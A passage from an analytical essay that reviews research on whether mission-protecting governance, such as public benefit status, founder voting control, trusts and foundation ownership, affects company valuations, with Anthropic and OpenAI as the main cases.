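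The 19 companies also had very different charters. Dammann found that some contained several provisions to protect the company's mission, while others had none. Averaging the companies' prices would therefore mix serious commitments with nominal ones.

This makes early claims of success hard to rely on. ImpactAlpha reported in 2021 that listed PBCs seemed to trade at a premium to their peers, but gave no figures or method. Such a premium might have come from a fashion for sustainable investments rather than any lasting advantage. AppHarvest, an indoor farming company that the article counted among the new listings, went bankrupt in 2023.

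Event studies of other commitments have larger samples. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, published a pledge to deliver value to workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. In *Stock market response to the statement on the purpose of a corporation*, Glambosky and Jory (2023) studied 163 listed companies whose chief executives signed the pledge. They found that the companies' shares performed better than expected in the days around its release.

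The result counts against the view that investors automatically dislike talk of other people's interests. But all 163 companies signed the same statement on the same day, so something else that affected large American companies that week could have influenced the result. The pledge was also not binding. Investors might welcome a promise that costs nothing and may win customers, but still object to a director with the power to keep it.

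### Do customers pay for trust?

If a mission structure makes customers more loyal, investors might benefit without caring about the mission. Veeva's management made this argument, and it could plausibly apply to Anthropic too, since Anthropic controls access to its corporate customers' data.

EIX's *Why the L3C Label May Not Help Socially Responsible Companies Sell More* describes a study of more than 300 consumers. Telling them that a company was a low-profit limited liability company, a legal form that may put a social mission ahead of large returns, did not make them more likely to buy its products. A bank that is about to build its systems around one AI model has much more reason than a shopper to study the seller's charter.

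Dorff and colleagues found that consumer-facing PBCs raised an average of about $13.7 million, compared with $6.6 million for other PBCs, and suggested that a social purpose may be worth more in consumer markets. But one company, the insurer Lemonade, raised $480 million. It sells to households, so it probably belongs in the consumer group. If it does, leaving it out reduces that group's average to about $8.7 million.

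*Signaling Authentic Corporate Social Responsibility and Financial Performance* (Arikan and Tosun, 2023) examined British companies that obtained B Corp certification, a private label for social and environmental standards, between 2006 and 2019. It compared changes in these companies' profitability with changes at similar companies without the label. Among private companies, the certified ones earned less relative to their assets than their counterparts, which gives investors a possible reason to demand a discount. However, the companies may have chosen to spend money on workers or the environment when they applied, in which case the label itself did not reduce their profits.

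### Unequal votes and the price of founder control

Anthropic adopted both a founders' share and a trust, and researchers know far more about founders' shares. Insiders who own more of a company's profit usually control more of its votes, but unequal voting rights let researchers separate the two.

*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) found that American companies whose shares carried unequal votes tended to be worth more when insiders were entitled to more of the profits, and less when insiders held more of the votes. The estimates were similar but less certain when the researchers tried to correct for companies choosing their own voting structures. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) offered a possible reason for the lower values. As the gap between insiders' votes and their financial stake widened, chief executives received more pay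 and more often made acquisitions that lost money for shareholders.

Anthropic's founders together own roughly 9% of the company but control every general vote, a wide gap between ownership and voting power. If investors do pay less for Anthropic because of its governance, the cause could be the founders' votes rather than the trust. The usual discount may be too large for Anthropic, though, because the trust can choose directors who could dismiss a founder, and most companies in these studies had no such body.

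The discount may also take years to appear. *What's in a Vote?* (Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter, 2008) found that companies with unequal votes sold for less relative to their financial performance at listing and for at least five years afterwards. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) found that such companies started with a premium over similar ones, but lost it within about six to nine years. The two papers disagree about the initial valuation. But if the second is right, we would expect enthusiastic trading in Anthropic's first month even if founder control lowers its valuation later. Investors may value a gifted founder's freedom at first and regret it once the founder's ideas are outdated.

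### Companies that foundations own

Denmark has a much longer record of mission guardians. Foundations control many of its large companies, including Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has spent years studying them.

In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues (2018) compared these companies with others in Denmark. The foundations rarely sold their shares, and their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. These findings support the part of the second claim about patience, but the patient investor here is the foundation, and outside investors may not share its time horizon.

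Foundation control doesn't seem to have led to poor returns. Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that foundation-controlled companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than those with dispersed or family owners. Børsting and Thomsen (2017), in *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour*, found that foundation-controlled companies also had better reputations, paid higher wages and kept their employees longer. The 2017 findings are probably the best evidence that guardians can help a company earn trust.

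Selection makes the evidence on foundation ownership harder to interpret, because founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 20 are strong and have a 60% chance of surviving for forty years, while the other 80 have a 10% chance. If foundations take over ten of the strong companies and change nothing, 60% of foundation-owned companies would be expected to survive, compared with about 16% of the rest. Foundation ownership would appear to improve survival even though it had no effect.

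Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing companies of similar age, size and industry, but they can't easily measure whatever made a founder confident enough to set up a foundation. Survival is also an imperfect measure of success for investors. A company can vanish from the records because a buyer paid its shareholders a generous price, which is much less likely when a foundation refuses to sell. Low borrowing helps a company through a recession, but it may also mean slower growth.

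Like Novo Nordisk's foundation, most of these guardians need the company's profits, so the evidence doesn't show how investors fare when guardians give up profit. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) did find that companies performed better when the foundation kept more distance from the company's management. The OpenAI Foundation's board began with nearly the same members as the company's, and by this evidence that may have been bad for investors as well as for oversight.

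### When growth is high

Dorff and colleagues explain why investors might accept a structure they dislike. American venture capital investment rose from $7.3 billion in 1995 to nearly $120 billion in 2018, but average returns fell sharply from their late-1990s peak, which suggests that there were too few excellent companies for the money available. A founder with a promising business could then insist on PBC status, just as they could insist on a higher price, and investors would accept it as part of the deal.

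This fits Anthropic's offering well. At $83 a share, buyers paid about 22 times the company's annual revenue, as estimated from its third quarter. If they had paid only 20 times, the company would have been worth about 9% less, a larger drop than the hypothetical governance discount.

But investors in a fast-growing company still care about some terms. OpenAI's investors insisted on removing the cap on their profits, but accepted a nonprofit that could choose the whole board. They seem to care about terms that would certainly reduce their returns, and much less about a power that the nonprofit might never use.

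If high growth is hiding a discount, the discount should appear as growth slows and be larger at companies with guardians than at similar companies without them. OpenAI's planned listing would help a little, because researchers could then compare how both companies' shares move on a day when guardians at only one of them stop a release. Two companies would still be a very small sample.
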